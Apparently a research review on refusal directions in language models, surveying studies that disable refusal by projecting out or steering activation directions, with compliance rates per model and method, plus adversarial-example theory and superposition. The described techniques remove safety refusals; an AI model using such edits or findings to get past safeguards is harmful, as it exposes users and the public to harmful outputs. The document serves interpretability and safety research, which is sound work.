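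Width affects this limit through c. If the readout's value stays constant while the activation's length grows as √d, c shrinks as 1/√d. For example, a cosine of 0.1 at a width of 1,536 falls to 0.055 at 5,120, and the number of directions that can each remove the entire readout rises from five to nine. This number grows in proportion to √d, more slowly than under addition, where it grows in proportion to d. If c stays constant, the number doesn't grow.

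The algebra describes a single edit at one layer, but it still bears on an experiment in which Wollschläger and colleagues projected out several directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Attacks succeeded more often as they projected out more directions. They interpret this as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal, but a single readout could produce the same result. In the example with x = tb, projecting out one direction removes a fifth of the readout, projecting out two removes two-fifths, and projecting out all five removes all of it.

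### Several readouts, or nonlinear ones

With several readouts, the limit depends on how the model combines them. Suppose there are M perpendicular readouts. If moving any one of them is enough, each allows up to 1/a² directions, for a total of at most

M/a²

If a push has to move all of them, each direction needs a cosine of at least a with every readout. Its cosine with their equal mixture is then at least a√M, and applying the original limit to that mixture gives

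1/(Ma²)

With five readouts and a = 0.2, the limits are 125 and 5, compared with 25 for a single readout, so extra readouts can give an attacker more options or fewer. The number of usable directions could grow with width if wider models developed more readouts that were each sufficient on its own, but the size of the space doesn't determine whether they do.

The 1/a² limit can fail when the readout is nonlinear. Suppose the model refuses when the part of the activation inside a five-dimensional subspace is longer than some threshold. If that part starts at zero, a push along any direction in the subspace works equally well, so five perpendicular directions all have the full effect. For small pushes, a smooth readout behaves like a linear one along its gradient, but the gradient can change as the push grows.

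The gradient can also vary from prompt to prompt. When it does, the limit applies to each prompt separately, and different directions may work on different prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, averaged the gradient of a model's prediction error at a hidden layer over two separate sets of examples and checked whether the two averages pointed in broadly the same direction. The averages generally agreed more often in wider models, including transformers built to differ in width. If refusal followed the same pattern, one fixed push might work on more prompts in a wider model, even if the number of separate directions stayed the same.

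## How many refusal directions have been found, and do larger models have more?

In the first count, from 2024, Arditi and colleagues found one refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models and used it to switch refusal on or off. The models came from five families and had widths from 2,048 to 8,192. To find candidate directions for each model, they used the difference-in-means method, which subtracts the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. When they added the best candidate to Gemma 7B's activations, the model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

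One direction was enough in large models as well as small ones. With it removed, Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters complied with 75, 75 and 79 per cent of one set of harmful requests. The rates for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters were 80, 61 and 63 per cent. These tests left out the system prompt, a developer's instructions placed before the user's message. With Llama 2's usual system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the rates were 23, 7 and 4 per cent. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the models were still obeying that instruction. If so, a model can decline a request without using its refusal direction.

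Arditi and colleagues' method can't show that a model has only one refusal direction. It produces a candidate for every layer and several token positions, then keeps only the most effective one, so it would return one direction even if the model had 50. They call their result an "existence proof" and leave better ways of finding directions to later work.

### Searching for a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent, which improves a candidate in many small steps, to search directly for directions that meet their two conditions, one on adding the direction and one on projecting it out. The directions they found were about as effective as difference-in-means directions and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the loss of accuracy was 40 per cent smaller on average.

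They then searched for refusal cones, in which every direction must meet the same conditions. To test a cone, they drew 256 random directions from it, projected out each one in turn, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models they tested, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families.

In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective once the cone had five dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether it helps to try several directions from a cone on each prompt and keep the best result. In the same model, success rose with the number of dimensions up to four and then levelled off. The cone did better than repeated random attempts with a single direction when there were few attempts, but with many attempts, random variation between answers mattered more than the choice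 of direction.

The count also depends on whether directions are tested by adding them or by projecting them out. Most directions from the higher-dimensional cones still caused refusal when added, even where projecting them out no longer suppressed refusal well. A single readout can produce the same asymmetry.

### Do wider models have larger cones?

Wollschläger and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5. In all four, the weakest directions became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, but more quickly in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger residual streams "allow for more distinct and orthogonal directions that mediate refusal", and give the widths of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models as an example.

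The table shows what else differed across those models. The last column gives the success rate on harmful requests after projecting out the single direction the search found.

| Parameters (billions) | Width d | Layers | Success with one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,536 | 28 | 54% |
| 3 | 2,048 | 36 | 68% |
| 7 | 3,584 | 28 | 69% |
| 14 | 5,120 | 48 | 76% |

Lack of room can't explain the smaller cones. The narrowest model has space for 1,536 exactly perpendicular directions, about 300 times as many as a five-dimensional cone needs. Width could still matter indirectly through training, for instance if wider models learn more ways to represent harmful requests.

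The comparison is also complicated because a single direction already worked better in the larger models. A small model would therefore fall below any fixed success threshold with fewer dimensions, even if each extra dimension lowered success by the same amount in small and large models. This doesn't explain why success fell faster in the small models, but it makes the number of dimensions above a threshold a poor measure of cone size. Dividing each cone's success rate by the model's one-direction rate would make the comparison fairer.

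A wider model also gives the search more numbers to adjust. A five-dimensional cone has 7,680 coordinates at a width of 1,536 and 25,600 at 5,120, and Wollschläger and colleagues fitted both to the same number of prompts. They tested the cones on separate prompts, so overfitting alone can't explain the larger ones. But the extra coordinates may still make it easier to find directions that work, regardless of how the model normally refuses.

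Comparing four models from one family can't separate these explanations, because the larger models are also more capable and may have learned to refuse in more varied ways. The comparison didn't include the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which would be a useful control because it has the same width as the 14-billion model. If its cone were larger, the difference would have to come from something other than width.

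### Perpendicular directions that still interact

Even if two directions, r and v, are perpendicular, projecting out r can weaken v in later layers. If a neuron in a later layer responds to r and writes its output along v, removing r stops the neuron from activating, and the component along v shrinks from that layer onwards.

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for this effect by finding a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model and measured the cosine between the activation and each direction at each layer. Projecting out either direction reduced the activation's alignment with the other in later layers.

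They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if projecting out either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They searched for refusal directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those already found. Several reduced refusal more than random directions did, but success declined as the search went on. This could mean the model has few independent directions, or that each added requirement makes the search harder.

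In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out four of these directions together worked better than projecting out the difference-in-means direction alone, though further directions helped less and less. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not improve results. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions belong to separate mechanisms.

Representational independence tests whether one direction changes how strongly another is present, but it doesn't test what later layers do with either, so two independent directions could still feed the same final readout. The search also applied the test only to the first 90 per cent of layers, because including the last layers restricted the model's output too much.

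Text can also weaken at least one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues searched automatically for text that would both make the model comply and suppress the first independent direction. The text they found weakened that direction considerably, and the model complied 36 per cent of the time, about as often as when they projected the direction out. With difference-in-means directions, the seven models complied between 53 and 80 per cent of the time.

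All of the searches may also have favoured similar directions, because they trained each direction to reproduce the same example answers. Those answers came from steering the model along its difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide distinct mechanisms and that other directions may remain undiscovered.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may refuse a request because it is harmful, because the model lacks the ability to help, or because the question is incomplete. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that look dangerous.

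In Gemma 2 9B, which has a width of 3,584, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Random directions at this width have a typical cosine of 0.017. Directions for the same kind computed from different prompts had an average cosine above 0.95, so the differences between kinds aren't sampling noise.

Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations had nearly the same effect. At the strongest setting, each direction made the model refuse at least about nine in ten prompts, whether harmful or harmless. The results were similar in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a much weaker effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for how often the model refuses.

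Strong steering makes the model refuse almost every prompt, which hides differences between the directions. At a medium strength in Gemma, the four directions for incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanising requests made the model refuse about 40 per cent of harmless prompts. The other seven made it refuse between 56 and 82 per cent. The directions seem to control the same behaviour, but some need stronger steering.

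The overlaps between the directions can explain this. Each direction's cosine with the average of all 11 is between 0.57 and 0.96, calculated from the full set of cosines that Joad and colleagues published. If refusal depended on a single readout along that average, a push along any of the directions would have at least 57 per cent of the effect of an equal push along the average itself.

Two directions can therefore be nearly perpendicular without controlling refusal independently. The directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that look dangerous have a cosine similarity of −0.06, but their cosine similarities with the average direction are 0.60 and 0.57. Either one can make the model refuse through the component it shares with the average.

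The remaining parts of the directions affect the content of the refusals. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for humanising requests, every refusal cited the model's limits as an AI. When they used the direction for inappropriate topics, every refusal cited safety or ethics. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that the request was unclear. These patterns were less consistent in the other two models.

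Projecting the directions out gave very different results. In Gemma, removing any one of ten of the 11 directions stopped at most 4 per cent of the model's previous refusals of harmful prompts, and removing the other stopped 14 per cent. These rates depend heavily on the prompts used to compute a direction. Removing the general safety direction stopped 2 per cent of refusals in Gemma, but removing a direction computed from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset stopped 76 per cent. In Qwen 7B, repeating one procedure with different random selections gave rates from 17 to 64 per cent. A direction with a low rate may therefore just be a poor estimate of one with a high rate, so the low rates in Gemma are weak evidence that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism.

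### Directions that have to go together

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) asked how many directions one has to remove before a model stops refusing. The method trains a classifier to tell activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. Winninger removed the first direction completely and the later ones partly, to limit damage to the model's other abilities. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

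| Model | Width d | No directions removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2,048 | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |

Removing one direction was enough to raise compliance above 50 per cent in the two smallest Qwen3 models, but the 8-billion-parameter model required removing three, and removing five wasn't enough for the 14-billion model. Some of the effect in the smallest model had little to do with refusal, since removing random directions raised its compliance from 22 to 45 per cent. In the 8- and 14-billion models, removing as many as ten random directions had no effect.

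A higher count here makes an attack harder, because the model keeps refusing until the attacker has removed all of those directions. A higher-dimensional refusal cone instead gives the attacker more options, because each direction in it works alone. Larger Qwen2.5 models seem to offer more alternatives, while larger Qwen3 models seem to require removing more directions together.

Width alone can't explain the Qwen3 results. Qwen2.5 14B is as wide as Qwen3 14B, yet in Wollschläger and colleagues' tests it complied 76 per cent of the time after one direction was removed. The two studies used different requests and graders, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of 70 percentage points between the two models. In Winninger's tests, one direction worked better in Qwen2.5 7B than in Qwen3 4B, even though Qwen2.5 7B is wider. The Qwen3 models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer,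 and the two generations were trained differently. Either difference could matter more than width.

The number of directions also depends on the method used to find them. In Qwen3 8B, removing five directions led to 73 per cent compliance with Winninger's method, 34 per cent with Wollschläger and colleagues' cone search, and 37 per cent with a method that computes a direction for each topic. Meeting the 50 per cent criterion takes three directions with Winninger's method and more than five with the other two.

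It's also unclear whether the later directions are refusal directions. When Winninger added them to Qwen3 8B's activations, the second caused some refusals but soon made the model produce nonsense. The third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. Only the first clearly met Wollschläger and colleagues' definition, which requires that adding a direction causes refusals and removing it prevents them. Winninger doesn't know whether the mismatch comes from an error in the experiment or a wrong assumption about how the model represents refusal.

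The result for Qwen3 14B is the hardest to interpret. Its refusals may depend on many more directions, or the method may have failed to find the right ones. The edits also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, and Winninger suggests this may reflect a limitation of the method.

### How training changes the count

Training may explain why models of the same width can behave so differently. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They then measured how this training changed the model's activations and split the change into perpendicular components, ordered by size.

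They measured how many components mattered by effective rank, the smallest number of components that accounts for a chosen share of the total squared change. After training on examples of refusals, the model had an effective rank of 1 throughout the first ten layers, which rose to a peak around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the rank kept rising through the last layer. The count for a single model can therefore vary with the layer and the kind of training.

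The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it in a later layer eliminated the refusals the model had learned. Smaller components responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as fictional framing or role-play. Removing one of these made the model vulnerable again to one family of jailbreaks but not to the others. An attacker might therefore have several useful directions that each work on only some prompts.

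Pan and colleagues expect the effective rank to rise with model size and data complexity, but they did not test this. Their method also measures only what the additional training changed. Llama 3.1 8B could already recognise harmful content, and the count would omit any directions that the training left unchanged.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, kept the width fixed and changed the training data. The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a width of 2,048. For each harmful prompt, Labunets subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts, then measured how widely the resulting vectors spread using their stable rank:

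stable rank = total squared length of the vectors / squared length along the single direction that captures most of it

The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and 5 if they are equally spread over five perpendicular directions. With 60 prompts it could have reached 60, but the measured values were about 1 to 3.

Labunets traces the low values to the repetitive way refusals begin. When a model learns to start its reply with a particular token, training pushes the last layer's activation towards that token's output vector. Let w_r be the vector for the desired token, and let p_k be the probability that the model currently gives to token k. The push is proportional to

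w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

If every refusal starts with the same word, w_r is the same for every prompt, so training moves all the activations in a similar direction, provided the second term doesn't vary too much. Training on refusals with more varied openings moves the activations in more varied directions.

To test this, Labunets took 40 chemistry prompts that OLMo did not refuse and trained separate copies of the model to refuse them. The number of different first tokens in the refusals was 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16, depending on the copy. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60 per cent of the prompts. The copies with more varied first tokens had a higher stable rank, and projecting out a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, which might defeat the added protection.

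This is the clearest evidence that the number of refusal directions can change while width stays the same, although it comes from one small model. It also suggests that the bigger Qwen2.5 models could have larger cones because they learned more varied refusals, rather than because they are wider.

The choice of refusals affects measurement as well as training. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more directions than refusals of harmful ones, with substantially more components needed to account for 80 per cent of the variation in activations. Some of that variation may come from the topics of the prompts, so the number of components isn't a count of directions that control refusal.

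Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A search that checks only whether the model complies could count both as refusal directions.

### What the counts measure

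The next table brings the results together.

| Source | Models | Width d | What the method counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models | 2,048–8,192 | Best single direction | 1 in each |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3 | 1,536–5,120 | Perpendicular directions that span a cone | Up to 5 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | One direction per kind of refusal | 11, overlapping |
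| Winninger | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 2,048 and 2,560 | Directions removed to exceed 50% compliance | 1 in each |
| Winninger | Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | Same | 3 |
| Winninger | Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | Same | Not reached with 5 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | Components of the change from safety training | 1 dominant, several smaller |
| Labunets | OLMo 2 1B | 2,048 | Stable rank | About 1 to 3 |

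Two of these numbers come from the designs of the studies. Arditi and colleagues kept one direction per model, and Joad and colleagues computed one for each of the 11 kinds they had chosen. The second number is much smaller when measured by stable rank, which their published cosines imply is at most 1.6, because so much of each direction lies along the average of the 11.

The cone results are minimums. Finding a five-dimensional cone shows that at least five perpendicular directions work, but failing to find a sixth doesn't show that none exists. A search can miss many directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, only one of the difference-in-means candidates passed Wollschläger and colleagues' checks, but their gradient search found a cone in the same model.

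Winninger's figures are closer to maximums, since better-chosen directions might achieve the same effect with fewer. They also depend on the 50 per cent threshold and on how completely the method removes each direction. Stable rank and effective rank describe measured activations without searching for an attack. However, they depend on the prompts, and activations can vary along a direction that doesn't affect refusal.

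Joad and colleagues cite work by Rimsky and colleagues that found linear directions for two other safety traits, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). As with refusal, a method that returns one direction per trait can show that at least one exists, but not whether a wider model has more.

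## Does high dimension give an attacker more control?

Research on image classifiers gives a broader reason to expect wider models to be easier to attack. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions about the data, nearly every input is close to an adversarial example, and that the change needed shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The same argument might apply to steering, because the layers after the point of steering also act as a kind of classifier. They take an activation and determine whether the model refuses or complies.

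### Most points lie close to any sizeable region

The theorems rely on concentration of measure, which means that most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator. Suppose a classifier gets every point wrong in a cap around the north pole that covers 1 per cent of the surface of a sphere of radius 1. In d dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator roughly follows a bell curve with a typical size of 1/√d, so the cap has to start at a height of about 2.33/√d. Most points are near height 0, so they are only about that far from an error. The distance is 0.059 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.033 in 5,120.

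Errors in any other arrangement would be even closer on average, because a cap is the shape that keeps a region of a given area furthest from everything else. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this fact to prove a limit for every possible classifier. If a classifier is right on a share p of the sphere, with p at least 0.5 but below 1, then up to a constant factor

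average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)/√d

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below with probability p. For p = 0.99, it is about 2.33. The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a targeted search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.23. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

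Improving a classifier's accuracy increases the average distance to the nearest error only slowly. To double that distance, a classifier with an error rate of 1 in 100 would have to reduce it to about 1 in 600,000. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, which is possible for the two spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained one such network using a design suited to the problem, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gets close.

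Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version that applies even to classifiers with no errors. It assumes instead that the data are not too tightly packed. Let V be the highest density of a class anywhere on the sphere, divided by the density of an even spread. If the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to that class, a random point from the class is either misclassified or within a distance α of another class's territory with a probability of at least

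1 − 0.63 V exp(−(d − 1)α²/2)

With an even spread, V is 1, and a change of size 0.1 is enough for at least 99.97 per cent of points in 1,536 dimensions.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument beyond spheres. They consider any data for which expanding a set that holds half of the probability by a distance α leaves out at most c₁ exp(−c₂dα²), for some constants c₁ and c₂. Spheres, cubes and bell-curve distributions all qualify, once one measures distances on a suitable scale. If the initial error rate is μ, an attacker can raise it to at least 1 − γ with changes slightly larger than

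[√ln(c₁/μ) + √ln(c₁/γ)]/√(c₂d)

The first term accounts for expanding the region of errors to half of the data, and the second for expanding it from there to nearly all of the data. On a sphere, raising the error rate from 1 to 99 per cent takes a change of at most about 0.15 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.08 in 5,120.

Mahloujifar and colleagues note that any unwanted event can be treated as an error. For steering, the error region could be the set of activations from which a model complies with a harmful request. The theorems' distances are measured on a sphere of radius 1, so they correspond to relative strength. If activation coordinates keep a typical size of 1, a relative strength of 2.33/√d is a push of about 2.33 at every width. With a push of fixed size, the number of usable perpendicular directions grows in proportion to width, so the theorems would favour attackers on wider models if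 their assumptions held for activations.

### Activations may occupy only a small part of the space

The assumption about density is hard to satisfy in high dimensions. Suppose every activation on harmful requests has a cosine of at least 0.2 with some common direction. This restriction is loose, but the region it allows covers less than one part in 10¹³ of a sphere in 1,536 dimensions, so V is above 10¹³. Shafahi and colleagues' formula then gives a negative probability for a push of relative strength 0.1, so it guarantees nothing. This is true of any relative strength below about 0.2, however wide the model is, because V grows with d as fast as the exponential term shrinks.

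*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives an example in which the data are packed so tightly that a robust classifier exists. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point on the sphere, and its density rises without limit towards that point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the two classes, and half of the first class lies at least 0.05 from it in any dimension.

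Pal and colleagues also prove that robustness requires some packing of this kind. If a classifier withstands nearly every change of size up to α, at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−dα). Packing isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. A robust classifier exists if the classes occupy regions that stay well apart, though the proof doesn't provide a way to train one. Pal and colleagues call this packing "concentration", which in the earlier theorems means the spreading effect that makes data vulnerable.

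An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows why adding dimensions does not necessarily help an attacker. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles the image's length as a vector. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier also doubles, so its size relative to the image stays the same. Ordinary training nevertheless produced classifiers that were easier to fool on the larger images, but classifiers trained on adversarial examples behaved roughly in line with the theorem.

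They then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The two have almost the same number of dimensions, 3,136 and 3,072, and both have ten classes. The photograph classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without training on adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, not to the number of dimensions.

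Image classifiers seem to be much less robust than real data would allow. For the original handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that holds 1 per cent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate such limits from samples of data. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), these estimates showed that the geometry of the data explains only a small part of the vulnerability of image classifiers, and a later, more accurate method strengthened that conclusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry is probably not a sufficient explanation.

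For language models, the relevant question is how much of the space the activations fill. Labunets measured a low stable rank for harmful prompts in OLMo 2 1B, which suggests that the activations fill only a small part. Stable rank is insensitive to small components, though, so the activations may still vary a little in many other directions.

Shafahi and colleagues respond to the objection that data may lie on a thin surface. They argue that adding random noise to every coordinate thickens the surface, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy data. This matters for steering because someone who edits activations isn't limited to those that text can produce. But noise with a fixed size per coordinate has a total length proportional to √d, so the noise and the final push together may make a large change even if the push is small.

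Some proofs assume random weights instead of making assumptions about the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in untrained convolutional networks of any fixed depth, with no restriction on width. Training changes the weights, so this doesn't show how vulnerable a trained model is.

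### Superposition as a rival explanation

Another explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that features overlap. If features share dimensions (superposition), an attacker can change many irrelevant features slightly, and the interference can add up in the readout of one important feature. In toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

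A simple calculation shows why the number of features per dimension matters. Take N features with unit vectors w₁ to w_N in d dimensions, and let an attacker change the strength of each feature j by a small amount δ_j. The readout of feature i changes by

δ₁(w_i · w₁) + δ₂(w_i · w₂) + … + δ_N(w_i · w_N)

Suppose the attacker can choose any set of changes whose squares add up to α². The best choice makes each δ_j proportional to the overlap w_i · w_j, and it changes the readout by α times the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. That sum includes 1 for the feature itself. If the vectors cover the space evenly, the sum is N/d, so

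largest change in the readout = α√(N/d)

The largest change is α without superposition and 2.2α with five features per dimension. The calculation leaves out the ReLU, which blocks some of the interference.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Then they measured how much changing the input vector by 10 per cent of its length could increase the network's error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a sharp dip when the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

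Next, Gorton and Lewis trained similar networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. Many were also more robust than other networks with the same amount of superposition, so robustness seems to depend on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

The evidence from realistic networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, strong attacks also raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, which is consistent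 with attacks working through many small overlaps. However, reconstruction accuracy is only a proxy for superposition, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. Their toy network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a few dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. To push an example from class i to class j, the best attack changes each input in proportion to

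v · (w_j − w_i)

where v is the vector the network uses to write that input, and w_i and w_j are the readouts of the two classes. Attacks found by an automatic search had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When two networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, 98 per cent of the attacks on one also worked on the other, compared with 5 per cent when the arrangements were unrelated.

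This mechanism applies less directly to steering. The factor √(N/d) arises because the attacker changes N feature strengths before the network compresses them into d dimensions. A steering attacker adds to the vector after that compression, so a push of size α along a readout direction of length 1 changes the readout by α, however many other features share the space. At the edited layer, superposition therefore changes the side effects of a push but not its strength. Superposition could still amplify the push in later layers if they compress features again.

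### Widening with a fixed number of features

The two accounts imply opposite effects of width on an attacker's control. If a model's errors keep the same share of an evenly filled space, widening it from 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions reduces the relative strength an attacker needs by 45 per cent. If interference is the cause and the number of features stays the same, the widening reduces the attacker's largest effect, α√(N/d), also by 45 per cent.

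The predictions differ because the sphere account holds the error rate constant as width grows, while the superposition account holds the number of features constant. Widening a real model may change both. A wider model may make fewer errors, but under the formula for spheres, its error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 90,000 to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. It may also store more features, and if their number grows in proportion to width, the superposition account predicts no change in vulnerability.

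Stevinson and colleagues varied both quantities in their toy network. The table shows the percentage of examples that the network still classified correctly under attack, with the number of classes in brackets.

| Classes per dimension | Width 2 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 (2 classes) | 92.0 (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8 (4 classes) | 87.2 (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0 (6 classes) | 59.0 (15 classes) |
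| 4 | 11.1 (8 classes) | 33.5 (20 classes) |

Some entries have nearly the same number of classes, though no two match exactly. The network with eight classes in two dimensions withstood 11 per cent of attacks, while the one with ten classes in five dimensions withstood 87 per cent. This supports the prediction that extra width protects a model if the number of features stays about the same. When networks had the same number of classes per dimension, the wider one also did better, except where each class had its own dimension, so that ratio doesn't fully explain the results. In a separate test with one dimension per class, Stevinson and colleagues made 1,000 attempts and found no attack that changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

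These networks are tiny, and a larger one may not use all its width. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a width of 384 on CIFAR-10 and varied the strength of weight decay. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations fell from 29 under the weakest decay to six under the strongest. As it fell, the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns of attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Extra width may therefore offer little protection unless training spreads the features over it. However, the correlation measures how well interference explains the form of an attack, not how often attacks succeed.

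Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary. Attackers look for whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and in a wide model that may be something other than superposition.

### How much text one activation can dictate

Fort directly measured how much an attacker can control language models of different widths. Fort added a vector to the activations of one or more tokens at the start of a text, just after the model looked up their embeddings. An optimiser adjusted this vector until the model's most likely continuation matched a random sequence of tokens. Each model's score is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate for each token whose activation they control, measured at the output length where half of the attempts succeed.

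The table gives the results for all eight models. The Pythia models come from the research group EleutherAI, and the Phi models from Microsoft.

| Model | Width d | Tokens dictated | Coordinates per dictated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
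| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27 | 28 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |

Within the Pythia family, the number of tokens an attacker can dictate is roughly proportional to width. A power law fitted to the five models has an exponent of 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.2. The trend is uneven, as the largest model is 25 per cent wider than the second largest, but the attacker could dictate 18 per cent fewer tokens. The parameter count also rises 40-fold across the family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

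Models of equal width can differ more than that. An attacker could dictate three times as many tokens with Pythia 1.4B as with Phi-1, although both have a width of 2,048 and similar parameter counts. Phi-1.5 allowed nearly twice as many as Phi-1 at the same width and size. Training or other design details can therefore matter as much as a large change in width.

A test within one model avoids these differences. Fort let the optimiser change only a random eighth, quarter or half of the coordinates in Pythia 1.4B, and the number of tokens it could dictate fell roughly in proportion. This is good evidence that control depends on how many coordinates an attacker can set, but the test didn't vary the model's width.

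Counting possible outcomes gives a reason to expect proportional growth. If each of the d coordinates carries p bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(dp) vectors. Dictating t tokens from a vocabulary of size W means being able to select any of Wᵗ sequences, so

t ≤ dp/log₂ W

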